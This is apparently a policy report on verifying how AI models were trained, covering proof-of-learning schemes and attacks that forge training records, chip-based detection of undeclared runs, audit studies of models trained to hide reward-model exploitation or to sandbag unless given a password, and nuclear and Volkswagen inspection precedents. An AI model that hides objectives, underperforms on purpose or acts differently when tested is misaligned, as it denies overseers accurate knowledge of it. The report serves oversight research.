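Re-running segments of training began as a way to settle disputes over who trained a model. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed that the real owner could prove they trained the model by producing checkpoints that a verifier could reproduce by re-running segments of the training. They argued that reconstructing such a record from the finished model would take a forger at least as much work as honest training.

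Five months later, Zhang and colleagues published an attack in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021). They slightly altered the training data so that training on it would push the parameters towards a model they already had. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes a forger who does a little honest training and then covers the remaining distance in one step with doctored data. Re-running that step produces the declared checkpoint, so the inspector sees no mismatch.

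The rule about seeds is meant to prevent this attack. To doctor the data, a forger has to know what the model's parameters will be when the data is used. If the data determines the starting parameters and the order of training, the forger has to choose the data before knowing either. Choi and colleagues believed in 2023 that their combined tests countered all the published attacks that would work on large models, but they did not prove that new ones would fail.

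A company under inspection is also harder to guard against than the forgers in these papers. Jia and colleagues worried about people who wanted to claim a model as their own while spending less than it cost to train. A company hiding a violation has the true record to work from and may be willing to pay for the computing twice. Shavit points out, however, that the inspector can keep some tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does. The company then has to commit to its record without knowing every test it will face.

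Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *OVIG* that an attacker can exploit the tolerance. They studied customers who pay an outside firm to train an existing model further. Their attacker knew the inspection rule and made changes that stayed within its tolerance. Such changes can alter the model's answers to chosen questions while leaving its overall test scores almost unchanged. Proof of learning, a memory-based test and another older method each missed the attack in at least one setting.

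### Inspection schemes in 2026

Su and colleagues' own scheme detected the attack in every setting they tried. It compares gradients, the adjustments that a training program calculates before it changes the parameters, because later steps in the calculation can hide a deviation. They set the tolerance for differences between gradients by running honest training on ten types of chip. The scheme adds 14.3 percent to the computing. Its false-alarm rate stayed below 0.5 percent per segment when the training setup did not change.

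Even that rate matters when an inspector checks many segments. If false alarms occurred independently at 0.5 percent, an honest company would have about a 39 percent chance of failing at least one of 100 checks. A failed segment should therefore lead to another re-run and some questions before anyone considers a penalty.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a scheme for checking individual updates as training happens. For every update, a program on the company's computers signs an entry that contains a compressed fingerprint of the parameters and hashes of the data, and links to the previous entry. The program also re-runs about 1 percent of the updates, chosen at random. In tests on models with up to 2 billion parameters, the scheme made training at most 19 percent longer. It detected added, removed and substituted data with near certainty in the amounts that earlier research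 had found sufficient to corrupt a model. But the scheme only works if the company cannot alter or imitate the signing program, which a determined company would probably attack first.

Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn removed the tolerance. Their software performs every sum in a fixed order, so different chips produce identical results down to the last bit. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters and published its data, its code and a hash for every step. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer and check for an exact match. The run had 80,957 steps, so they hope many volunteers will each check a few.

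Training with exact matching was about five times slower than with ordinary software, which would stretch the 52-day run in the example to about 260 days. Gensyn's arithmetic library is also proprietary, so an independent inspector would want to examine it before relying on it.

| Scheme | Largest model in the tests | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 1 billion parameters (memory test only) | 1.3 percent, plus any re-runs | Misses small additions of data |
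| Su and colleagues | Language, image and diffusion models | 14.3 percent more computing | Depends on an honestly set tolerance |
| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion parameters | Up to 19 percent more time | Depends on a program the company could attack |
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.6 billion parameters | About five times slower | Too slow for most commercial training |

These tests are far smaller than the training runs that regulators care about most. Donaghy and colleagues' model took about 4 × 10^21 FLOP to train, 4,000 to 5,000 times less than the example.

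Zero-knowledge proofs might one day remove the need for re-running. They let a company prove a statement to an inspector without revealing the data or parameters behind it. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), some certify every update in a training run, while others require less computation but certify only that a checkpoint reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chose. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof of the second kind for language models. A proven score is useful evidence of how well a model performs, but it does not establish which data the company used. Proofs of every update would show that, but Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes a little under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, 20,000 times smaller than the one in the example.

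The practical arrangements are also unfinished. Scher and Thiergart list partial re-running as one option for verifying international agreements, but it needs computing infrastructure that rival governments both trust, which they call "a tall order". A national regulator dealing with a company in its own country has an easier task because it can set up a secure room under its own law. Choi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a way to reduce the equipment needed. The company would re-run a chosen segment on its own chips, saving checkpoints closer together. The inspector would then choose one of the shorter segments between checkpoints, and the process would repeat until a segment was short enough to check with little computing power.

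### Runs that nobody declared

None of these methods can find a run that the company left out of its declaration. The inspector draws segments only from declared runs, so re-running more of them doesn't make a secret run any easier to find. A company could keep a perfect transcript of a harmless model's training and train a forbidden model on other chips, or on the same chips the following month.

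Compute accounting, which compares declared work with the capacity of known chips, might expose the missing run. Scher and Thiergart suggest that each data centre keep a registry of its chips' work, and that inspectors could check the registry by re-running some of the work it lists. In a 90-day quarter, the 10,000 chips in the example provide 900,000 chip-days, and the declared run uses about 520,000 of them. The remaining 380,000 are enough for another 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company says it used them to serve customers, the inspector needs to test a sample of that work too. Inspectors may also have to monitor fairly small data centres, because Scher and Thiergart expect that several groups of around 5,000 chips could cooperate on one large run.

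Shavit's system would collect evidence from the chips. At random moments, each chip would copy the part of the model in its memory and record a hash of the copy. Inspectors would later examine randomly chosen chips, and the company would have to supply a training transcript that explained every hash. A hash with no matching transcript would point to an undeclared run.

The number of chips to examine depends on how many the secret run uses. Shavit considers a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP spread over a year, which would need about 4,000 H100s working at their theoretical maximum. If the company owns 100,000 chips, a randomly chosen chip has about a 4 percent chance of having taken part. With one copy every ten days on average, a chip that took part has a 95 percent chance of having recorded at least one hash in the past 30 days. Each examination therefore has about a 3.8 percent chance of finding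 evidence, and about 60 examinations over the year give a 90 percent chance of finding some. A run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would require about 24,300 examinations because it could use so few chips.

This method requires a complete list of chips, since inspectors can't choose a chip that isn't on it. Shavit would build the list at the factories that make the chips. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make sufficiently advanced ones. But companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips by then, many without the necessary security features. Chips used for other work, such as climate modelling, would also need exemptions until inspectors could reliably tell that work from AI training. Shavit's guarantee covers only the chips that a company allows inspectors to monitor.

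### What auditors can learn from a genuine record

Even a genuine training record may not let an auditor predict what the model will do. Anthropic tested how well auditors could do this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Some of its training documents described the supposed flaws, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They also trained the model not to reveal this objective, then asked four teams who knew nothing about the objective to investigate the model.

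*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective in the exercise that Goyal and colleagues cite. The team restricted to ordinary queries failed.

The result supports giving auditors inside access, but four teams are a small sample. The successful teams had both the model's parameters and its training data, so it is unclear from the experiment how they would have done with only one. The training data was also unusually revealing, because the documents described the flaws in plain language that an auditor could search for. A model might acquire a similar objective from ordinary training without any document describing it.

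Later experiments suggest that access to the parameters is often not enough. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied models that deliberately perform below their ability in tests. One group prepared five models, some of which underperformed unless the question included a password. Another group had to identify the underperforming models without knowing how any of the five had been trained. In the first phase, these auditors spent up to 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining their internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, missed one that was underperforming and wrongly accused all three honest ones.

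The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the underperforming models to full performance, which let the auditors identify the one they had missed. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, and the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. Permission to train a copy of the model is therefore worth asking for, mainly because training helps measure what the model can do.

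Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, using an AI system as the auditor. They prepared 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The auditor found the behaviour in 35.5 percent of attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58 percent when it had a tool that wrote many varied openings for the model to continue. Tools for examining the model's internal activity helped with some of the easier models, but on average they made the auditor slightly worse at the harder ones, partly because it followed false leads.

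The auditor's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across the tools, it succeeded in 51.3 percent of attempts on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour. The rate fell to 22.2 percent on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against disclosure. An auditor with the training record would know which kind of model it was dealing with and might see the behaviour directly. But neither Taylor and colleagues nor Sheshadri and colleagues gave their auditors the training data, so the value of the record by itself is still largely unmeasured. An experiment that gave some teams only the parameters and others only the training record would help regulators decide what to demand.

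Sheshadri and colleagues' work also suggests that a company would need to hide very little data. They planted a behaviour in a model with 70 billion parameters using 40,000 documents. At 1,000 tokens each, these would make up less than three millionths of the 15 trillion tokens in the example. An inspector who re-ran 100 of 1,000 segments would have only a 10 percent chance of choosing the segment that contained them. But companies usually do this kind of training in a short stage near the end, and processing 40 million tokens would take only about 12 chip-hours. Inspectors should therefore re-run short later stages in full and use random sampling only for pretraining.

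## Nuclear inspectors in South Africa and Iraq

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with governments that really were hiding something, whereas in experiments on checking training records, researchers play the cheat. Wasil and colleagues named nuclear inspection as the closest precedent for inspecting AI developers. In the early 1990s the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) investigated secret bomb programmes in South Africa and Iraq at the same time, with many of the same staff. South Africa had already dismantled its weapons and mostly cooperated, while Iraq, which had never finished a weapon, lied about its programme for years.

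The distinction between correct and complete declarations dates from this period. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of conversations recorded by the US national laboratory PNNL, former inspectors recall working out the phrase "correctness and completeness" in the office of Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general. They had debated whether a correct declaration was automatically complete, and decided it was not.

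### South Africa's uranium

South Africa secretly built six nuclear devices and made the uranium core for a seventh. By September 1991 it had melted down the uranium and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It then declared its uranium to the IAEA without mentioning the bombs. Stumpf, who chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling, argued in 1995 that the treaty did not apply to past activities, so South Africa had no duty to reveal a programme that had ended.

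The IAEA's member states asked it to check that South Africa's declaration was complete. South Africa first offered the operating records of the pilot plant that had made all its highly enriched uranium, the kind used in bombs. The inspectors explained in the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) that these records were not enough. They also obtained the plant's accounts, its electricity records since 1980 and its managers' yearly figures for missing material. The rules required South Africa to keep such records for only five years, but many went back to the mid-1970s.

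The records could have been forged, so the inspectors took samples to the FBI and to agencies in other countries. These agencies dated the ink and all reached the same result. One inspector, who reconstructed 15 years of operations with a hand calculator, told PNNL that the record-keepers had personal quirks he did not think anyone could fake.

The central check was a uranium balance. Enrichment sorts uranium atoms but does not create or destroy them. Natural uranium contains 0.711 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant divides it into a small enriched stream and a large depleted one, which engineers call tails. Apart from losses, this means:

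uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the enriched product + uranium-235 in the tails

An inspector who knows the feed and the tails can therefore calculate how much enriched uranium the plant should have produced and compare that with the amount in storage.

South Africa's managers had measured the tails carelessly because the material had little financial value. *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (Cochran, 1994) gives their mass as 370,643 kilograms, with an average of 0.456 percent uranium-235, or about 1,690 kilograms of uranium-235. But the average was uncertain by 0.071 percentage points, or about 263 kilograms of uranium-235. *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (Albright, 2015) lists 385 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in the seven bomb cores, or 55 kilograms each. The uncertainty in the tails alone was equivalent to more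 than five bombs.

In 1992 the inspectors reported an "apparent discrepancy" in the balance but gave no figure. South African officials later said publicly that the discrepancy was less than a fifth of 526 kilograms, their estimate of the uncertainty at two standard deviations. Cochran inferred that between 88 and 105 kilograms of uranium-235 seemed to be missing, enough for about two more bombs.

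Members of the team made four more visits. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), they reviewed particular periods of operation and shutdown with South African officials. They also read old technical reports on problems peculiar to the plant, such as uranium lost in chemical reactions. These explanations substantially reduced the discrepancy. The inspectors separately used the plant's operating records to calculate how much highly enriched uranium it could have made, and the result matched the declaration too. In September 1993 they judged it "reasonable to conclude" that the balance was consistent.

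The IAEA again gave no figure, so outsiders cannot tell how close the match was. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* attributes the match to previously unreported uranium from the weapons. This is hard to reconcile with the IAEA's audit, which found that the weapons uranium was already back in the declared stock when inspections began.

Some work took much longer. In 1993 the inspectors still had not resolved a discrepancy at a second plant, which made fuel for power stations. Albright describes years of further measurements on thousands of waste drums, which added a relatively small amount to the declared stock. The IAEA did not formally conclude until 2010 that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

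### A shed in the Kalahari

The uranium figures proved accurate, but the inspectors had missed the bomb programme. Before their 1992 report, they had asked to visit Vastrap, a military range in the Kalahari Desert, because of information they had received. There they saw a corrugated metal shed, which their hosts said the air force used as a store and workshop. The inspectors took environmental samples and reported no evidence of nuclear testing.

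The shed covered a shaft that South Africa had dug for an underground nuclear test. The test never took place, so the inspectors' statement was true, but they did not realise what they were looking at. Kelley (2020), an American weapons engineer on the IAEA's team, recalls in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* that the hosts had hidden the top of the shaft under a stand for draining engine oil. Kelley dates the first visit to 1993, but the IAEA had already described the shed in 1992.

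The inspectors also visited Building 5000, near Pretoria, which their hosts described as an abandoned laboratory for reactor experiments. Kelley identifies it as one of the most important buildings in the early weapons work. South Africa had let the inspectors into every place they asked to see, and in September 1992 they reported finding no evidence that its list of facilities was incomplete.

The amount of uranium was harder to explain. Demetrius Perricos, who led the team, told PNNL that the inspectors would eventually have had to raise the subject of weapons themselves, because nobody would make so much highly enriched uranium just to fuel one research reactor. He said this in hindsight, and the 1992 report contains no such suspicion. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about the bombs on 24 March 1993.

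### After the announcement

De Klerk had ordered the destruction of the programme's documents a week earlier, and officials finished destroying them the day before the speech. But they had kept a log book for each completed weapon and records of what had happened to its uranium. The inspectors interviewed the main staff and compared the serial numbers on surviving parts with the log books. Perricos and a Norwegian colleague who could read Afrikaans spent about four days in a vault cross-checking papers. An audit of transfers between the nuclear agency and the weapons factory indicated that all the highly enriched uranium had come back. Nobody had kept records of the ordinary and depleted uranium used in experiments, so the inspectors could not check this material in the same way.

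Kelley describes one interview that worked particularly well. The inspectors had discovered a small explosives bunker near Potchefstroom on their own and picked up a metal fragment there. Laboratory tests found traces of highly enriched uranium on it, although South Africa had declared none at the site. The inspectors asked about the experiments there without revealing the result. Their hosts explained that the factory had made the metal parts on the lathes it used for bomb cores, which accounted for the traces. The answer was more convincing because the hosts did not know what the inspectors had found.

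Cooperative witnesses can still be unreliable. Stumpf later said that after the first factory-built device in 1982, the others followed "at an orderly pace of less than one per year", but the IAEA's chronology lists no further device until 1987. Kelley attributes the gap to a serious safety defect, and writes that other histories have ignored the gap or covered it up.

South Africa also barred inspectors in advance from investigating foreign suppliers or the aircraft and missiles that might carry the bombs. At Somchem, an ammunition plant near Cape Town, managers showed the inspectors a publicity film to pass the time. The film showed machines winding fibre into tubes, a technique also used to make gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The inspectors asked to see the workshop, but their hosts refused because centrifuges were outside the scope of the investigation.

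The IAEA already knew that South Africa had tried to develop centrifuges. Its 1992 team had seen carbon-fibre rotors at the main nuclear site, where officials said they had abandoned the work. But Kelley thinks the agency gave up too easily at Somchem. He writes that the centrifuge equipment and documents later disappeared, and that many South Africans joined Abdul Qadeer Khan's smuggling network, which supplied nuclear technology to Iran and Libya.

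The agency then lost most of its own evidence. Kelley reports that a search in 2004 found almost none of the detailed records and photographs, and that when some turned up in 2008, a clerk destroyed them. Anyone checking the inspectors' reasoning now has to rely on two short reports and the memories of the people who were there.

### Documents and a standoff in Baghdad

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council required Iraq to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear work, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. Britain's representative told the IAEA's board that Iraq's first two declarations had been "seriously deficient".

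Inspectors who visited Iraq in July and August 1991 got a wealth of information from very close interrogation, according to the IAEA's *Rapport sur la quatrième inspection effectuée en Iraq par l'AIEA*. The Iraqis admitted that they had meant to deceive the previous team in at least one case, but they were still reluctant to say who had supplied their centrifuge project.

The best evidence in Iraq came from documents. During the IAEA's sixth inspection, from 22 to 30 September 1991, a team led by David Kay entered buildings in Baghdad where Iraq kept the nuclear programme's files. Iraqi officials seized one set of documents from the inspectors. When the inspectors refused to hand over a second set, guards stopped them from leaving, and they spent four days in the car park with the documents. Iraq let them go after pressure from the Security Council.

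The documents described work on bomb design. Iraq then sent a letter that, according to the next IAEA team, confirmed the documents and the agency's conclusions. Iraq also acknowledged that Al Athir, a complex it had declared as a materials research site, had a wider purpose. The documents were less useful in interviews. Inspectors on the IAEA's eighth mission found the answers vague, especially when their questions drew on the seized reports. The Iraqis knew which reports the inspectors had, so they could tell how little they needed to admit.

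Outside information was sometimes wrong. UNSCOM directed the IAEA's tenth inspection team to a site where UNSCOM suspected Iraq had an underground reactor for making plutonium. The team searched the site and the surrounding area in detail and found no underground facility.

### Hussein Kamel's defection

Iraq excused its missing papers by telling inspectors that its nuclear commission had almost stopped work after the invasion of Kuwait, and that someone else must have handled the centrifuge files because the project belonged to a different organisation. On 8 August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. The IAEA (1995) reported that Iraq then handed over hundreds of thousands of pages, including the centrifuge files.

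Iraq took inspectors to a large cache at Haider House, a farm belonging to Kamel, and blamed him for hiding it. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the material revealed concealed work on centrifuges and on the explosive part of the bomb. It also included several hundred pages on the role of Iraq's intelligence service. The IAEA (1997) recorded that Iraqi officials denied this role until inspectors showed them copies of the documents.

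Iraq revealed the cache on 20 August, and UNSCOM's *Note for the File* dates the inspectors' three-hour meeting with Kamel to the evening of 22 August. Kamel therefore did not have to tell the inspectors anything to get the papers released. Iraq had to assume he would talk, and was better off producing the documents first.

At the meeting Kamel also said that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons, and that he had ordered the destruction of its chemical weapons himself. This was largely true, but Kamel had spent years organising the deception, and Iraq had destroyed the weapons in secret, with no inspectors present. *Aziz-Butler 3 August Talks*, a record of a 1998 meeting in Baghdad, shows UNSCOM's chairman Richard Butler still asking for the 1991 orders on which weapons to declare, destroy or keep.

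The nuclear inspectors were more confident. By late 1997, according to the United Nations' *IAEA Calls It 'Highly Unlikely' That Iraq Engaged in Proscribed Activities* (1997), they had a "technically coherent picture" of the secret programme and only wanted to clear up some remaining questions. Iraq made this harder by telling the IAEA in May 1997 about a high-level government committee, then claiming that the committee had never existed. The IAEA suspected that such a committee might still be directing concealment.

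### Private interviews in 2002 and 2003

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and returned in November 2002. UNMOVIC, which had replaced UNSCOM, now worked alongside the IAEA. According to the United Nations, Blix, now UNMOVIC's chairman, told the Security Council in January 2003 that one important question was how many banned weapons might remain undeclared and intact.

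A new Security Council resolution gave inspectors the right to interview Iraqis in private. Previously, government officials known as minders had often sat in. RFE/RL reported that Blix told reporters such interviews were "not useless", but that Iraq was a totalitarian country and had intimidated witnesses before. In an extreme example of the danger, members of Kamel's own clan killed him within days of his return to Iraq in February 1996.

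By 28 January 2003 UNMOVIC had asked 16 people for private interviews and held none, according to a statement published by the IAEA (2003). One man arrived with an Iraqi official and insisted on a witness. The first private interview took place on 6 February, the day after US Secretary of State Colin Powell presented his case against Iraq to the Security Council. It lasted three and a half hours, according to VOA's *UN Inspectors Conduct Private Interviews with Iraqi Scientists* (2003).

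The next dispute was over tape recorders. UNMOVIC refused to allow them because a tape would let the Iraqi authorities hear everything a scientist had said. Reuters reported that, as of 18 February, UNMOVIC had held only three private interviews without a tape recorder. The IAEA had more success with some witnesses, and questioned a scientist from the old centrifuge programme alone, according to UN News' *UN inspectors continue efforts to interview Iraqi scientists* (2003). A biologist came to an appointment with UNMOVIC but refused its terms. On 7 March Blix told the Security Council that UNMOVIC had asked 38 people for interviews and that ten had accepted its terms, seven of them in the previous week.

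The refusals were weak evidence of hidden weapons, because a scientist with nothing to hide also had good reason to want a witness or a tape, to prove to the authorities that he had not betrayed them. Suppose that nine in ten scientists with a secret would refuse a private interview, and that eight in ten with no secret would also refuse. A refusal would then only slightly raise the odds that a scientist had a secret.

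The same day, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. Blix had found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, but he could not account for everything Iraq had once possessed. The United States and its allies invaded on 19 March. In 2004 the American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, had destroyed most of its chemical and biological weapons in the early 1990s, and had no significant stocks left. Suspicion had therefore lasted more than a decade after most of the weapons were gone.

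### When records and interviews are enough

The two cases suggest that records and interviews can settle whether a declaration is complete if the inspected party wants the inspectors to believe it. They also suggest that determined concealment tends to fail because of someone the inspected party does not control. Both conclusions need some qualification.

South Africa wanted people to believe its uranium figures, and its records and staff made that possible. But it concealed its bombs until it chose to announce them, and it kept its suppliers secret throughout. Inspectors who receive excellent cooperation on one subject should not assume they will receive it on others.

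By 2003 Iraq had strong reasons to convince inspectors that it had no banned weapons, but it lacked good evidence. It had destroyed weapons without witnesses and withheld or destroyed many of the relevant records. It had also lied so often that even its true statements were hard to believe. A party that may later need to prove its innocence has to keep reliable records from the beginning.

Outside sources were important in both countries. A Soviet satellite spotted the Kalahari test site in 1977, and the Soviet Union alerted the United States. Outside information led the IAEA back to the site before South Africa admitted anything, and Kamel's defection exposed papers that four years of inspections in Iraq had missed. But inspectors found the September 1991 documents in Iraq by searching offices, and de Klerk revealed South Africa's bombs himself. Two cases are a small sample, and a biased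 one, because it leaves out concealments that were never discovered.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A uranium balance works because mass is conserved, so removing 55 kilograms of uranium from a store leaves it 55 kilograms lighter. Copying an AI model's parameters, however, leaves the original files unchanged. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 200 billion parameters takes up 400 gigabytes, and an employee could carry it out on a pocket-sized drive.

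Destruction is also harder to verify for AI models than for bombs. South Africa melted its bomb cores into metal that inspectors could weigh and analyse, but an AI company can delete a forbidden model in front of an inspector and keep a copy elsewhere. The nuclear inspectors had the same problem with paper records, the part of their work that most resembles controlling AI models. Perricos told PNNL that his team took truckloads of South African weapons records into the desert and burned them, but could not be sure that no copies existed. No one could remove what the engineers had learned either, as the Khan network showed.

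The closest equivalent to uranium in AI is computing power. Inspectors can count chips and compare their capacity with the declared work, much as the IAEA compared the South African plant's electricity use with its output. But a missing quantity of highly enriched uranium is dangerous whatever its owner intends, while the same number of chip-hours could have trained a harmless model or a forbidden one. The fragment at Potchefstroom also still had traces of uranium about three years after the explosion, but a chip keeps no trace of the models it has trained unless someone designs it to, as Shavit proposes.

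The people AI inspectors interview should be easier to protect than those interviewed in Iraq. Iraqi scientists had to fear for their lives, and UNMOVIC could do little to keep them safe. An engineer who talks to a regulator in a country with working courts risks a career and perhaps a lawsuit, and a law can reduce both risks.

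## Volkswagen's hidden emissions code

From 2009 to 2015 Volkswagen and its subsidiaries sold about 585,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that cut pollution during official tests and let it rise on the road. Schmidt (2016), in *Beyond a One-Time Scandal*, puts the number of affected cars worldwide at about 11 million. South Africa and Iraq had hidden whole weapons programmes from inspectors, but Volkswagen hid its software in cars that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) examined and approved every model year.

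The Justice Department published the fullest account of the deception, a statement of facts that leaves out individuals' names. When Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017, it agreed that everything in the statement was true.

### How the software recognised a test

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides and soot, and reducing one tends to increase the other. Contag, Li and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, explain that feeding some exhaust back into the engine lowers nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which wears out the soot filter. They cite a New York lawsuit alleging that Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, when the rules required 120,000. Volkswagen's larger engines injected a urea solution into the exhaust instead. Using less of the solution on the road allowed a smaller tank, a bigger boot and fewer service visits.

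Regulators test cars on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The driver follows a published speed profile. The main American city test lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 kilometres. Anyone can repeat the test fairly because the profile is published, but a manufacturer can also write software that recognises it. American law calls such software a defeat device if it makes the emissions system less effective in conditions drivers can reasonably expect to meet, with exceptions such as protecting the engine from damage.

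In the design that Contag and colleagues describe, the engine's computer switched to test mode at start-up if temperatures and air pressure were within certain limits, as they usually were. It then looked for signs that the car was not being tested. It measured the time *t* since the car had first passed a set speed and the distance *d* the car had travelled, and compared them with up to ten pairs of curves, most of them drawn around a known test:

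lower curve at *t* ≤ *d* ≤ upper curve at *t*

Once the car had gone outside every pair of limits, the software switched to normal mode. A car on the city test averages 34 kilometres per hour, so it covers roughly 6 kilometres in ten minutes. A car that covers 18 kilometres in that time on a motorway cannot be taking the test.

If the software wrongly stayed in test mode, the car ran cleaner, but this put extra stress on the exhaust system. When parts began to fail in customers' cars in 2012, engineers suspected this was the cause. They changed the software to start in normal mode and switch to test mode when it recognised a test. They also added a check for steering wheel movement, which doesn't occur when a car is tested on a dynamometer. Volkswagen told regulators and customers that the resulting 2014 update would improve the cars.

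### What Volkswagen had to declare

American rules already required carmakers to document software of this kind. They define an auxiliary emission control device as any part of the design that senses conditions such as speed or temperature and adjusts the emission controls in response. Under the EPA's *Information requirements* (2011), a manufacturer had to list every such device, state what it sensed and controlled, and explain why it was not a defeat device. The manufacturer also had to report changes made during production and say why each was made and how it affected emissions. The EPA could demand detailed calibration settings and any information needed to show that a car had no defeat device.

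The test results in Volkswagen's applications were genuine, but the lists of control devices left out the software that made the cars pass. Employees also described the emissions technology to regulators in detail at meetings without mentioning the software. An official could have checked every test figure without discovering the omission.

The duty to declare still helped the regulators later. In November 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of, among other things, failing to disclose, describe and justify the control devices in its larger engines, according to a copy of the announcement on ScienceBlog. The omission was itself a violation, however the company explained the software.

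### From the road tests to the admission

The first evidence came from outside testing. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of three diesel cars for a research group, the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT). A West Virginia University team drove the cars on the road with portable instruments, and CARB's laboratory tested two of them on a dynamometer. The project award was only about $69,000, according to a presentation by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

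Two of the three cars were Volkswagens. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reported that one emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as American rules allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times as much. The limit was 70 milligrams per mile, so a car at 35 times the limit emits almost 2.5 grams per mile.

Those measurements showed that something was wrong but not what caused it. A fault or unusual driving might have explained them. After Volkswagen staff learned of the results in March 2014, supervisors decided to hide the defeat device while appearing to cooperate. CARB ran more tests and asked increasingly specific questions. In October 2014 Volkswagen employees gave it several false explanations, including driving patterns and technical problems. The company also kept offering repairs that did not address the real cause.

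The regulators' strongest leverage was their power to keep new cars off the market, and they threatened not to certify Volkswagen's 2016 models. On 18 August 2015, Volkswagen supervisors approved a script for the next day's meeting with CARB that continued the concealment in the hope of winning approval. At the meeting, one employee disobeyed instructions and told CARB that some of the cars treated emissions differently on a dynamometer than on the road. On 3 September, a supervisor formally admitted that the cars had a defeat device but pretended not to have known about it before. The EPA issued a notice of violation on 18 September, which covered four-cylinder diesels from model years 2009 to 2015, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

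The same threat had failed a few months earlier. In January 2015 CARB refused to approve the 2016 cars with larger engines until Audi, which made those engines, confirmed that they did not have the same problem. Audi employees falsely confirmed this on 24 March, and CARB approved the cars the next day. Withholding approval does little good if a regulator will grant it in return for an unverified statement.

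In November, CARB's *Air Resources Board notifies Volkswagen about additional diesel engine violations* reported evidence from further testing that the larger engines also broke emissions rules. The EPA found that the cars changed their settings one second after the opening phases of the standard test ended, and that emissions were high from the start if a test began differently. Volkswagen denied having installed forbidden software. Audi then admitted to three undeclared control devices and conceded that one was a defeat device. It did not concede until July 2016 that parts of two of them were defeat devices.

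Interviewing the right engineers might have ended the deception much sooner. Some engineers objected to the software in 2006, but a supervisor told them to go ahead and not get caught. Others raised concerns about the steering-wheel check before a supervisor approved it in 2013. But the plea agreement describes meetings where Volkswagen's representatives gave prepared answers, and no one told American regulators the truth until August 2015. Inspectors should choose their own witnesses, although the engineers who objected might have stayed silent even if they had been interviewed.

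Documents later showed who had known about the code. In a May 2006 email, an engineer warned colleagues that the function was "pure" cheating on the test and could not be used as it was. Before an order to preserve records took effect in September 2015, a company lawyer made remarks that several engineers understood as advice to delete files. Prosecutors nearly lost much of the evidence when about 40 employees deleted thousands of documents, many of which Volkswagen later recovered. An inspector who suspects a violation should therefore copy the records before revealing the suspicion.

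Volkswagen agreed to pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Prosecutors also indicted six executives and employees.

### Reading the engine code

Code review revealed how Volkswagen's defeat device worked and how widely the company had installed it, but only after other methods had exposed the cheating. Contag and colleagues reviewed the code without the company's help. They downloaded firmware, the software stored in the engine's computer, from Volkswagen's official website for repair shops, and got older versions from enthusiasts who modify engine software to improve performance.

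The same enthusiasts traded leaked copies of Bosch's technical documentation. Bosch made the engine computer and wrote its software, which carmakers adjusted by changing numbers called calibration constants. The documentation shows each function in a diagram and names its variables. The researchers could not be certain the leaked documents were authentic, so they compared important parts with the firmware and found that they matched.

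The diagram of Volkswagen's test detector is on page 3,102 of a document whose page numbers run to 8,771. Its label translates as "customer-specific acoustic condition", which suggests engine noise, so a reviewer reading only the labels could easily have skipped it. The researchers established its purpose by plotting its curves beside official tests, and one pair of curves closely followed the American city test.

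They then wrote a program called CurveDiff to look for the same design in other firmware. It works in four steps:

1. It translates the firmware into a form that makes it easy to trace where each value comes from and where it goes.
2. It finds every use of a standard routine that reads a value from a curve.
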